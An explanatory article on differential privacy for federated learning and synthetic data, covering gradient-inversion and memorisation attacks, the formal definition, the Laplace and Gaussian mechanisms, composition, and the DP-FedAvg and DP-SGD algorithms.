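# Differential privacy in federated learning and synthetic data: what it guarantees and what it costs in accuracy

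## Why can federated learning and synthetic data still leak personal information?

Federated learning and synthetic data let organisations use sensitive records without sharing them. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model on data they keep, and send out only changes to the model. With synthetic data, an organisation fits a model to its real records and releases artificial ones instead. Both methods reduce the number of people who handle personal data, but neither limits what an outsider can work out from the material that is shared. Differential privacy provides such a limit by mathematically bounding how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases. Engineers usually achieve it by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy.

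### How federated averaging works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They were working at Google on models for phones. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a cohort, a random fraction of the clients, and sends each of them the current model parameters $w_t$.
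2. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the vector that measures how the model's error changes as each parameter changes), moves the parameters a short step against it, and repeats, often for several passes over the data.
3. The client returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference between these and $w_t$ is the client's update.
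4. The server averages what comes back, weighting each client by its number of examples $n_k$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in \text{cohort}} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in \text{cohort}} n_k .$$

A client with 300 examples therefore counts three times as much in the average as a client with 100. The result becomes the starting model for the next round. If every client took a single step on all its data before reporting, this would be ordinary gradient descent spread over many machines. Clients take extra local steps because phones have slow connections, and with these steps McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication.

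Federated learning has two main settings. Cross-device learning runs over very many small clients, and the standard example is Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestion among the features that Google has trained this way. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes typical systems as having a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds in total. Most phones take part once, if at all. Cross-silo learning involves perhaps 2 to 100 institutions, each of which can join every round. In Sweden, for example, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a joint model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and the national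 privacy authority, IMY, advised them on the law in autumn 2022.

The privacy argument for federated learning is data minimisation. An update is computed from the client's data, so it cannot contain more information than the data do, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. That expectation is reasonable, but it is not a bound, and a footnote in their paper gives a counterexample. If the model's inputs are word counts, a word the user never typed contributes nothing to the gradient, so the non-zero entries reveal which words the user did type. Avent and colleagues state that the baseline system has no formal privacy guarantee.

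### What one update can give away

The word-count case might look like a quirk of a crude model. It is not, and a little calculus shows why. Take a hospital that computes an update from a single patient, whose record is $x = (52, 1, 140)$: age, smoker, systolic blood pressure. The first layer of the network is linear, so a neuron in it computes $a = W \cdot x + b$, with one weight per input and a bias $b$, and passes $a$ on if it is positive. Write $s$ for the rate at which the error $L$ changes with $a$. Raising the bias by a small amount raises $a$ by the same amount. Raising the $j$-th weight raises $a$ by $x_j$ times as much. Hence

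$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = s, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = s\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L / \partial W}{\partial L / \partial b} = x .$$

If $s = -0.3$, the hospital sends a weight gradient of $(-15.6, -0.3, -42)$ and a bias gradient of $-0.3$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly 52, 1 and 140. The server does not need to know $s$, the patient's outcome or anything about the later layers. Sending new parameters instead of the gradient does not help, because after one training step the parameters have changed by the gradient times a step size, which cancels in the division. The method fails only if the neuron is inactive for this patient, since both gradients are then zero, but a layer has many neurons and one active neuron is enough.

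Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that shared gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyzes everything it receives. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the input data can be recovered from the gradients of any network built from fully connected layers, provided the gradients do not vanish.

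Real clients train on batches, and averaging over a batch makes individual records harder to recover. If the batch also includes a second patient, $(70, 0, 120)$, with $s = -0.1$, the division gives a weighted mixture of three quarters of the first patient and one quarter of the second. The result, $(56.5, 0.75, 135)$, matches neither patient. But if some neuron is active for only one patient in the batch, the mixture for that neuron has a single term, and the division recovers that patient's record exactly.

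A malicious server can recover a client's records by tampering with the model it sends out. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the server keeps a neuron's weights fixed and changes only its bias from round to round, which moves a dividing plane through the client's data. Whenever one more record crosses the plane, the change in the gradient isolates that record. The attack perfectly recovered batches of up to 4,096 records, in tables as well as images, without any knowledge of how the data were distributed. It needs many rounds against the same client and assumes that the client computes one gradient over its whole dataset each time. The paper reports that servers that only observe have achieved perfect recovery for batches of about 25 records.

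Recovering photographs requires a different method, because image networks seldom begin with a fully connected layer of this kind. The attacker starts from random pixels, computes the gradient they would have produced, and adjusts the pixels until that gradient matches the one the client sent. Geiping and colleagues used this method to recover recognisable photographs from a large trained network, and several images from a batch of 100. The amount that leaked varied widely between images, from two clear pictures of fish to almost nothing of a black swan.

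Researchers disagree about how worried a hospital or phone maker should be about this second method. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker favourable conditions (a batch of one, the correct label, no dropout), but the attack still failed against most modern image models. It recovered nothing from three object detectors under normal training, and a partly recognisable picture from only one of five current image classifiers. Small design choices mattered a good deal, and changing the order of operations inside one network was enough to make a successful attack fail. They conclude that reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server is improbable in well-tuned vision systems. That seems right for the case they tested, but they left out malicious servers, whose tampering they say clients can detect,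 and attackers with a good prior model of what the data look like. They also leave open whether the result applies to other kinds of data. The literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) records that the attacks have spread to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to text.

### Generators and memorisation

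A generator is an algorithm or model fitted to real records and then used to produce new ones. It may be as simple as a set of noisy frequency tables from which a program draws rows, or as large as a neural network that generates images. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes why people want synthetic data. A company holds customer purchases, or a hospital holds diagnoses, that data scientists could put to good use, but privacy law or a promise to the customers prevents it. A table of invented people with the same patterns seems to solve this problem, since no row in it belongs to a real person.

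A synthetic data generator is meant to reproduce the same patterns as the real data, and one that simply copies its input does this most faithfully. Rules about the form of the output do not help much either. An older standard, k-anonymity, requires every record in a release to match at least $k-1$ others, but Cormode and colleagues note that a generator can satisfy it by printing each true record $k$ times.

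Large generators sometimes copy their training data, and the best-known case dates from January 2023. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, was trained on 160 million captioned pictures, including the Wikipedia portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. When Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, gave the model her name as a prompt, it reproduced the portrait nearly pixel for pixel. They searched for such copies systematically, generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all, and looking for captions where ten or more of the 500 were almost the same. A model that is creating new pictures should produce a different one from each random starting point, so repeated near-identical pictures suggest that it is reproducing a training image. They extracted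 over a hundred near-identical copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together.

The search recovered only about a hundred images despite its scale, and it favoured duplicates, which models memorise far more readily than images that appear once in the training data. That may reassure someone whose record appears once in a huge dataset, but it should not reassure patients in a small medical one. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators of the same family on heart, knee and brain scans and on X-rays, using between 242 and 10,000 training images, then generated as many images from each model as it had been trained on. On average, 37.2% of the training images reappeared, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies of a patient's scan.

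Those figures depend on what counts as a copy. The detector counted flipped, rotated and slightly recoloured versions as copies, and a manual check of samples found that it had wrongly flagged between 5% and 15% of the new images. Some of the knee "copies" kept the overall anatomy but lost the fine detail. But false alarms at that rate cannot explain the result. More training data, smaller models and random alteration of the training images all reduced the copying, while longer training increased it. An older type of generator, trained on the X-rays, made decent images with almost no copies. So memorisation is not inevitable, but a hospital cannot rule it out just because its images are synthetic.

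### Who can look, and what they can learn

Recovering a patient's record from a gradient and recovering a portrait from an image generator are both reconstruction attacks, in which the attacker uses what they can observe to obtain hidden values or whole records. (Nasr and colleagues use "reconstruction" only for completing a partly known image, and call recovering a whole image "extraction".) Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has a record and guesses whether it was in the training data. If a model's training set consists of heart failure patients, learning that a neighbour was in it reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.

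Researchers have often reported the success of attacks as an average over everyone in the dataset, which can hide differences between individuals. Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich and his colleagues measured the risk to each patient by attacking models trained on seven medical datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. A statement from Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, says that standard evaluations can miss serious risks to individuals, particularly those from underrepresented groups.

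The attacks that are possible also depend on what the attacker can see. In the basic scheme, the server sees the most because it receives every client's update separately in every round. A cryptographic technique called secure aggregation can restrict it to the sum of the updates. Other clients see only the shared model in each round they join, but they can compare one version with the next. This comparison reveals little about any one phone in a cohort of thousands. If there are only two hospitals, however, one that knows the average, its own contribution and the weights can calculate the other's parameters by subtraction. Secure aggregation would not prevent this.

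In the Swedish pilot, IMY judged that either provider could obtain personal data from the other through membership inference or model inversion (an attack that works back from a trained model to its training data). It considered this cumbersome but possible, and so concluded that exchanging what the models had learned would count as disclosing personal data. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result. They add that Swedish regulators have since grown more favourable to federated learning where the specific risks have been assessed.

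The remaining observers are the people who use the trained model or the synthetic dataset, including the engineers who receive the model, anyone whose phone runs it, and anyone who downloads the dataset. These observers never see an individual update, but they may number in the hundreds of millions and can take as long as they like. An organisation can remove a file from its website but not from the computers of people who already have it, and they can try attacks developed after its release.

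That matters because the attacks have kept improving. In 2016 McMahan and colleagues described the sum of many gradients from a dense model as a harder target, though they granted that attacks were still possible. Nine years later Diana and colleagues extracted thousands of records from such sums. A test like the one by Valadi and colleagues is useful evidence about the attacks they ran, but tells us little about others. An older result also gives reason to doubt that clever ways of hiding data will be enough. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database that holds one secret bit for each of $n$ people and answers questions like "how many people in this group have a 1?". They proved that if the errors in the answers are small compared with $\sqrt{n}$, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct nearly all the bits. Their proof depends only on how accurate the answers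 are, not on how the database produces them. Anyone who wants to answer many questions and protect the people in the data must therefore accept some inaccuracy. What could an organisation promise those people, in exchange for that inaccuracy, that would hold even against attacks not yet invented?

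## What does differential privacy promise?

*Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that a formal version of a privacy goal proposed by the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977 cannot be achieved. The goal was that nobody should learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. Suppose that a woman keeps her height secret, but an attacker knows she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights by nationality then reveals her height. The attack works just as well if she is left out of the data.

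Dwork instead proposed measuring only the extra risk that people take by joining a database. Differential privacy limits the difference between what comes out with a person's data in the database and what comes out without them. The harm to the woman does not count, because she would have suffered it either way.

### The definition

Let $M$ be a procedure that takes a dataset and releases something computed from it, such as a count, a trained model or a synthetic table. $M$ uses random numbers, so the same data can give different results on different runs. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

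$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one record. For now, take a record to be everything the dataset holds about one person.

The set $S$ stands for anything an observer might look for in the output, such as "the count is above 200" or "the model completes this sentence with my phone number". An attack is a rule that accuses someone after certain outputs, and those outputs form a set $S$. Since the inequality holds for every $S$, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also points out this advantage. The probabilities come only from the random numbers inside $M$. The definition does not depend on how the data are distributed, how much computing power the attacker has or what the attacker already knows.

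The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how much more likely one person's record can make any outcome. For small $\varepsilon$ it is close to $1 + \varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a factor of about 1.1. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7. The definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so the same factor limits how much less likely the record can make an outcome. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, every dataset would produce the same distribution of outputs, and the release would be useless.

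The remaining term, $\delta$, allows for rare failures. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes it as the probability of the events that the analysis may ignore, and suggests keeping it to about one in a million or less. The field's founding paper gives an example where $\delta$ is too large. A procedure picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's full record. Any particular record affects the output with probability only $1/n$, so the procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$, yet it exposes somebody every time. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeats the usual advice to keep $\delta$ far below $1/n$.

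The founding paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), defined differential privacy without $\delta$ and called it $\varepsilon$-indistinguishability. This version is now called pure differential privacy. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added $\delta$.

In the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) emphasise that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm. Many procedures for the same task can satisfy it, and some are far more accurate than others. It is also a property of the procedure, not of a particular output. If a hospital publishes "212 patients", a reader cannot tell from the number whether the hospital added noise that rounded to zero or added no noise at all. Publishing an exact count cannot satisfy pure differential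 privacy. If the count is 212 with a certain patient and 211 without, the output 212 has probability one in the first case and zero in the second, and no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds that ratio.

### Neighbouring datasets and sensitivity

Researchers use two main versions of "identical except for one record". Under the add-or-remove version, $D'$ has one record more or one fewer than $D$. Under the replacement version, which the 2006 papers used, both datasets have the same size and one record has different contents. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure that guarantees $\varepsilon = 1$ under add-or-remove may guarantee only $\varepsilon = 2$ under replacement. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues therefore describe a replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same $\varepsilon$. They also describe a variant that swaps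 a record for a blank one, which keeps the size fixed but means almost the same as add-or-remove. Anyone comparing two published values of $\varepsilon$ needs to know which version each one uses.

The amount of noise a release needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one such change can alter the computed quantity. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its heart failure patients returned within 30 days. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. If the hospital divides the count by age band, each patient falls into only one band, so the total change across the table is at most 1 when a patient is added or removed and at most 2 when one patient replaces another (one band loses a patient and another gains one), however many bands there are. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues showed that such a table therefore needs much less noise than under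 earlier methods, which treated every cell as a separate question.

Some quantities have no finite sensitivity, such as the total number of days that patients spent in hospital, because a single patient could have stayed for any length of time. The hospital can solve this by counting at most 30 days for each patient, which makes the sensitivity 30 and the total slightly too low. It cannot use the longest stay in its own records as the limit, because sensitivity is a maximum over all possible datasets, and noise scaled to the actual longest stay could itself reveal information about the patient who had it.

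### Adding the noise

The Laplace mechanism is the standard tool for a single count. The hospital adds to the count a random number $y$ whose density is proportional to $e^{-|y|/b}$. This density is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero. The scale $b$ is the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that the true count is 212, that it would be 211 without one particular patient, and that $\varepsilon = 1$, so $b = 1$. If the hospital releases 213.4, the noise is 1.4 if the patient is in the data and 2.4 if not. The ratio of the two densities is $e^{-1.4}/e^{-2.4} = e$, or about 2.7. If the hospital instead releases 211.3, that number is 0.7 below 212 and 0.3 above 211, so the ratio is $e^{-0.7}/e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.67. The distances from any released number to 212 and to 211 differ by at most 1, so the ratio always lies between $1/e$ and $e$, as the definition requires for $\varepsilon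 = 1$.

The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$, here 1.4, and exceeds 3 in either direction only 5% of the time, so the hospital will usually publish a figure between 209 and 215. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the scale is ten times larger and the usual range is 182 to 242. The amount of noise does not depend on the number of records, so an error of 3 would hardly matter in a national count of 21,200 but would make a count of 4 on a single ward close to useless.

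The main alternative is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With counts of 212 and 211, the logarithm of the ratio at an output $y$ is $(y - 211.5)/\sigma^2$. This grows without limit as $y$ grows, so no $\varepsilon$ covers every output, and the mechanism needs a positive $\delta$ for the rare outputs in the tail. It does not fail like the procedure that publishes a random record. An output just beyond the limit exceeds $\varepsilon$ by only a little, which Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues call graceful failure as opposed to catastrophic. Steinke gives the exact relation for sensitivity $\Delta$:

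$$\delta = \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \rho}{\sqrt{2\rho}}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{\sqrt{2\rho}}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. For one count with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this gives $\sigma \approx 4.2$, three times the standard deviation of the Laplace noise.

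Gaussian noise becomes worthwhile when a release contains many numbers. The Laplace mechanism measures sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in all of them (the L1 norm), while the Gaussian mechanism uses the straight-line length of the change (the L2 norm). If one patient can change each of 100 counts by 1, the L1 sensitivity is 100 and the L2 sensitivity is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. At the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the noise added to each count needs a standard deviation of 141 with the Laplace mechanism and 42 with the Gaussian. An update to a neural network can contain millions of numbers, so the gap there is far wider.

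### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a neighbour is in the heart failure dataset and already has every other record. Before seeing the release, the attacker assigns some odds to the neighbour being in it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies those odds by the probability of that output with the neighbour's record included, divided by its probability without it. Pure differential privacy caps this ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore end up assigning a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ to the neighbour being in the data.

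| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor on the odds, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are worst-case bounds, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at $\varepsilon = 8$ the bound is weak, since an attacker who thought a neighbour very unlikely to be a patient could become almost certain that they are one. With a positive $\delta$, rare outputs can exceed the bound. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues report that analysts typically choose an $\varepsilon$ below 1 for simple statistics and relax it to 10 or less in deep learning. So a "differentially private" result may allow anything from a slight change in an attacker's odds to a 22,000-fold one.

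The same factor applies to the probabilities of a release's consequences. If an insurer would have a 10% chance of raising a patient's premium after a study that excluded the patient, including the patient's record raises that chance to at most 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$. Dwork and Roth describe the promise to a patient who allows their data to be used as "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise." That is a fair summary at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but not at $\varepsilon = 8$.

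### Composition

Organisations seldom publish just one number. Steinke gives the example of an employer that pays for health insurance and can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the number goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant. Adding independent noise to each count would hide a change of one. But if the employer could see the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, averaging the results would reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

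Composition theorems describe how this loss accumulates. The simplest, basic composition, adds up the values of $\varepsilon$. When two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing both outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so the largest possible ratio is $e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}$. *Our Data, Ourselves* proves that the values of $\delta$ also add up, and that both sums hold even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. An organisation can therefore fix a total, the privacy budget, and divide it among everything it plans to compute. A larger share makes one result more accurate and leaves less for the others. The sums hold even if organisations with data on the same people do not coordinate, but the total risk to those people still grows with every release. The Harvard Privacy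 Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* page likewise describes privacy as a risk that builds up each time someone processes a person's data.

For pure differential privacy, basic composition is the best possible rule. Steinke proves this with a set of counts that all go up by one when one particular person joins. Some outputs reach the full ratio, but only if the noise in every count is positive, which has probability $2^{-100}$ with 100 counts. Accepting a small $\delta$ lets us ignore such events.

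The improvement comes from looking at the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio for the output that actually occurs. A positive loss is evidence that the person is in the data, and a negative one is evidence against. In a single $\varepsilon$-private step, the loss always lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, but its average is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one both with and without the person. Over $k$ steps the averages add up, while the fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with $\sqrt{k}$. The resulting rule, advanced composition, gives a total of

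$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2} k \varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per step and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, basic composition bounds the total $\varepsilon$ over 1,000 steps at 100, and advanced composition bounds it at 21.6. For 100 steps, the bounds are 10 and 5.8. For 10 steps, basic composition gives the smaller bound, 1 compared with 1.7. Both bounds are valid, so an analyst can use whichever is smaller.

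A training run may have thousands of steps, and adding up a separate $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for each one loses precision. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, instead tracked the distribution of the privacy loss. They showed that with Gaussian noise the total loss over many releases is also normally distributed, with an exactly known mean and variance. By contrast, when the steps have different values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, computing the best possible total is provably hard.

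The version now in common use is zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, from Bun and Steinke (2016), in a paper with the same main title. A procedure satisfies it with parameter $\rho$ if its privacy loss $Z$ obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le e^{t(t+1)\rho} \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0 .$$

The right-hand side is the value that the left would take if $Z$ were normal with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. This is exactly the privacy loss of Gaussian noise with $\rho = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so in effect a procedure satisfies zCDP if its loss is no worse than that of some Gaussian mechanism. Over several releases, the values of $\rho$ simply add. A purely $\varepsilon$-private step counts as $\rho = \varepsilon^2/2$, which allows Laplace and Gaussian steps to share one account. At the end, the analyst converts the total once:

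$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Suppose each round of training adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation 20 times the sensitivity. Each round then has $\rho = 1/800$, and 1,000 rounds add up to $\rho = 1.25$, which converts to $\varepsilon = 9.6$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Doubling the number of rounds doubles $\rho$ but raises $\varepsilon$ only to 14.3. Real training often achieves a lower $\varepsilon$ because each round uses a random sample of the data. The conversion slightly overestimates $\varepsilon$, so it leads to more noise than necessary. For the 100 counts above with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, it requires noise with a standard deviation of about 53, while the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives 42.

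### Post-processing

Processing a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee, provided the processing does not use the original data again. This follows from the definition. If someone applies a function to the output and the result falls in some set, the original output must have been among the values that the function maps into that set, and the definition already covers every set of outputs.

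The hospital can therefore round its noisy counts, or replace a negative count with zero, without weakening the privacy guarantee. A company can also query a privately trained model any number of times, and the owner of a private generator can draw as many synthetic rows from it as they like. Attackers can't weaken the guarantee by processing the release either. Dwork and Roth describe two cases in which someone identified people in "anonymous" records by matching the records against another source. One used the public voter roll to identify the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts, and the other used ratings on the Internet Movie Database to identify Netflix subscribers. Such matching is also post-processing, so a differentially private release remains protected whatever other datasets appear later.

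The condition about the original data is easy to break by accident. If an engineer trains five private models and keeps the one that scores best on the real records, choosing it is another computation on those records and needs its own share of the privacy budget.

### Choosing the privacy unit

So far, a record has meant all of one person's data. In many datasets, a record is a single visit, message or photograph, and the guarantee then protects only that one item. The unit of data by which neighbouring datasets differ is called the privacy unit, and Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues call it paramount for understanding a guarantee.

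A guarantee for one record extends to a group of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. Removing $k$ records one at a time takes $k$ steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step can multiply the ratio by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the bound for the group is $k\varepsilon$. If a dataset has a visit-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a patient with 200 visits has a personal bound of 20, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of 485 million. A positive $\delta$ grows even faster, to $\delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$ for the group. For this patient, that is 4.6 billion times the original, so even a $\delta$ of one in a million leaves no guarantee. Under zCDP with Gaussian noise, the query's sensitivity to a group of $k$ records is $k$ times its sensitivity to one, so $\rho$ grows by a factor of $k^2$.

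Bounds like these can be pessimistic, because a person's records may push a result in different directions. But an ordinary count can reach the worst case. If the hospital publishes its total number of visits with Laplace noise of scale 10, one patient with 200 visits shifts the total by 200, and noise with a standard deviation of 14 cannot hide that. Counting at most ten visits per patient works better. The sensitivity for a whole patient is then 10, so the same noise gives every patient $\varepsilon = 1$, but the total leaves out any visits beyond a patient's tenth.

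In federated learning, the natural unit of privacy is the client. This is usually the right unit for phone keyboards, since it covers everything a user has typed on the device, though someone with two phones gets twice the $\varepsilon$. When the clients are hospitals, a client-level guarantee hides whether a hospital took part, which requires an enormous amount of noise if there are only a few hospitals. But the patients are the people who need protection, and a patient who has attended two of the hospitals appears in both datasets. Some systems define the unit by time instead. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for each day of a person's data adds up to 36.5 over a year under basic composition.

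Text is even harder to protect, and Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues note the difficulty of finding a suitable unit of privacy for it. If a woman messages five friends about an illness, their phones also contain her secret, so protecting everything on her own phone does not hide it.

Group privacy also explains why making $\varepsilon$ extremely small can't solve these problems. Changing all $n$ records turns any dataset into any other of the same size, with a total privacy loss of at most $n\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/n$, that total is close to zero, so all datasets of that size produce nearly the same output. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues concluded that a useful statistic must always leak a measurable amount about each person, whereas a good cipher's leakage can be vanishingly small.

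### What the promise leaves out

Differential privacy lets an analyst learn facts about a population, and those facts can affect individuals. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows a certain man smokes raises his premium. He is worse off and the insurer knows more about him, but the same would have happened if he had stayed out of the study, so on this view the study did not leak his information.

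This is the right distinction for research, since without it nobody could publish anything useful about smoking. But it may disappoint people who expect more from "privacy". A shop could train a model with a strict guarantee and then use it to guess which customers are pregnant from what they buy. The guesses could be accurate even though each customer's own record had little influence on the model. Preventing this requires limits on how the shop uses the model, which no choice of $\varepsilon$ provides.

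The guarantee also covers only what the procedure releases. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues describe it as a guarantee of anonymisation, separate from consent, openness about how an organisation uses data, and limits on who can see the raw records. In the setting that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues study, a trusted server holds the entire database and adds noise only to its answers, so a thief who breaks into the server gets the exact records.

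## How is the guarantee added to federated training?

In federated training, the server releases a new model every round, so the guarantee has to cover thousands of releases computed from the same clients' data. Engineers limit how much each client can influence a round, add noise in proportion to that limit, and calculate the total privacy loss over all rounds.

### DP-FedAvg

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added these steps to federated averaging. In the simplest version of their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, all $K$ clients have equal weight and each round runs as follows:

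1. The server includes each client in the cohort independently with probability $q$, so the expected cohort size is $qK$.
2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data and computes its update $\Delta_k$.
3. The client clips the update to a maximum length $C$, using $\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert\Delta_k\rVert)$.
4. The server sums the clipped updates, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every coordinate, and divides by the expected cohort size:

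$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{qK}\left(\sum_{k \in \text{cohort}} \text{clip}(\Delta_k) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right).$$

If $C = 1$, an update of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, is scaled down to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has the same direction. An update to a neural network can be any length, so the sum would have no finite sensitivity without clipping. Clipping ensures that adding or removing a client changes the sum by at most $C$. For a client that takes part, the privacy loss from one round is therefore $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$ in zCDP, which depends on the noise multiplier $z$ but not on $C$.

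The server divides by the expected cohort size because the actual size depends on who joined. If it divided by the actual size, one extra client would also change the weight of everyone else's update. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues analysed a version that uses the actual cohort, with a minimum denominator, and their bound on its sensitivity has an extra factor of two. They also cap each client's weight, which in ordinary federated averaging grows with the client's number of examples.

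A phone may take hundreds of training steps on thousands of sentences, but it clips only the combined update, once, at the end, so the guarantee covers all the training data on the phone. On a public dataset with 763,430 users, ordinary training with 100 users per round predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time. DP-FedAvg matched this accuracy with $\varepsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, but it needed about 5,000 users per round and roughly 60 times as much computation.

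### DP-SGD inside one institution

DP-FedAvg adapts differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) describes for data held in one place. A hospital using DP-SGD picks a random batch of its records and computes a separate gradient for each record. It clips each gradient to a length of at most $C$, adds the gradients together, adds noise with standard deviation $zC$, divides by the batch size and takes one training step with the result.

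Many engineers already clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clip the batch average. This does not protect anyone's privacy, because a single extreme record can still determine the average's direction. Clipping each record's gradient separately limits that record's influence, but *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it takes considerably more computation and memory.

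DP-SGD protects one record, such as one patient's row in a hospital's table, whereas DP-FedAvg protects a whole client. Hospitals that train a model together can therefore protect individual patients by each running DP-SGD on their own records before sending an update.

### Choosing the clipping bound

Lowering $C$ reduces the noise but shortens more of the updates, and clients with unusual data tend to lose the most. The best value varies between models and usually falls during training, because updates get shorter as the model improves. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues tuned $C$ by experiment. They also tried clipping each layer separately, with a limit of $C/\sqrt{m}$ for each of $m$ layers, which keeps the whole update within $C$.

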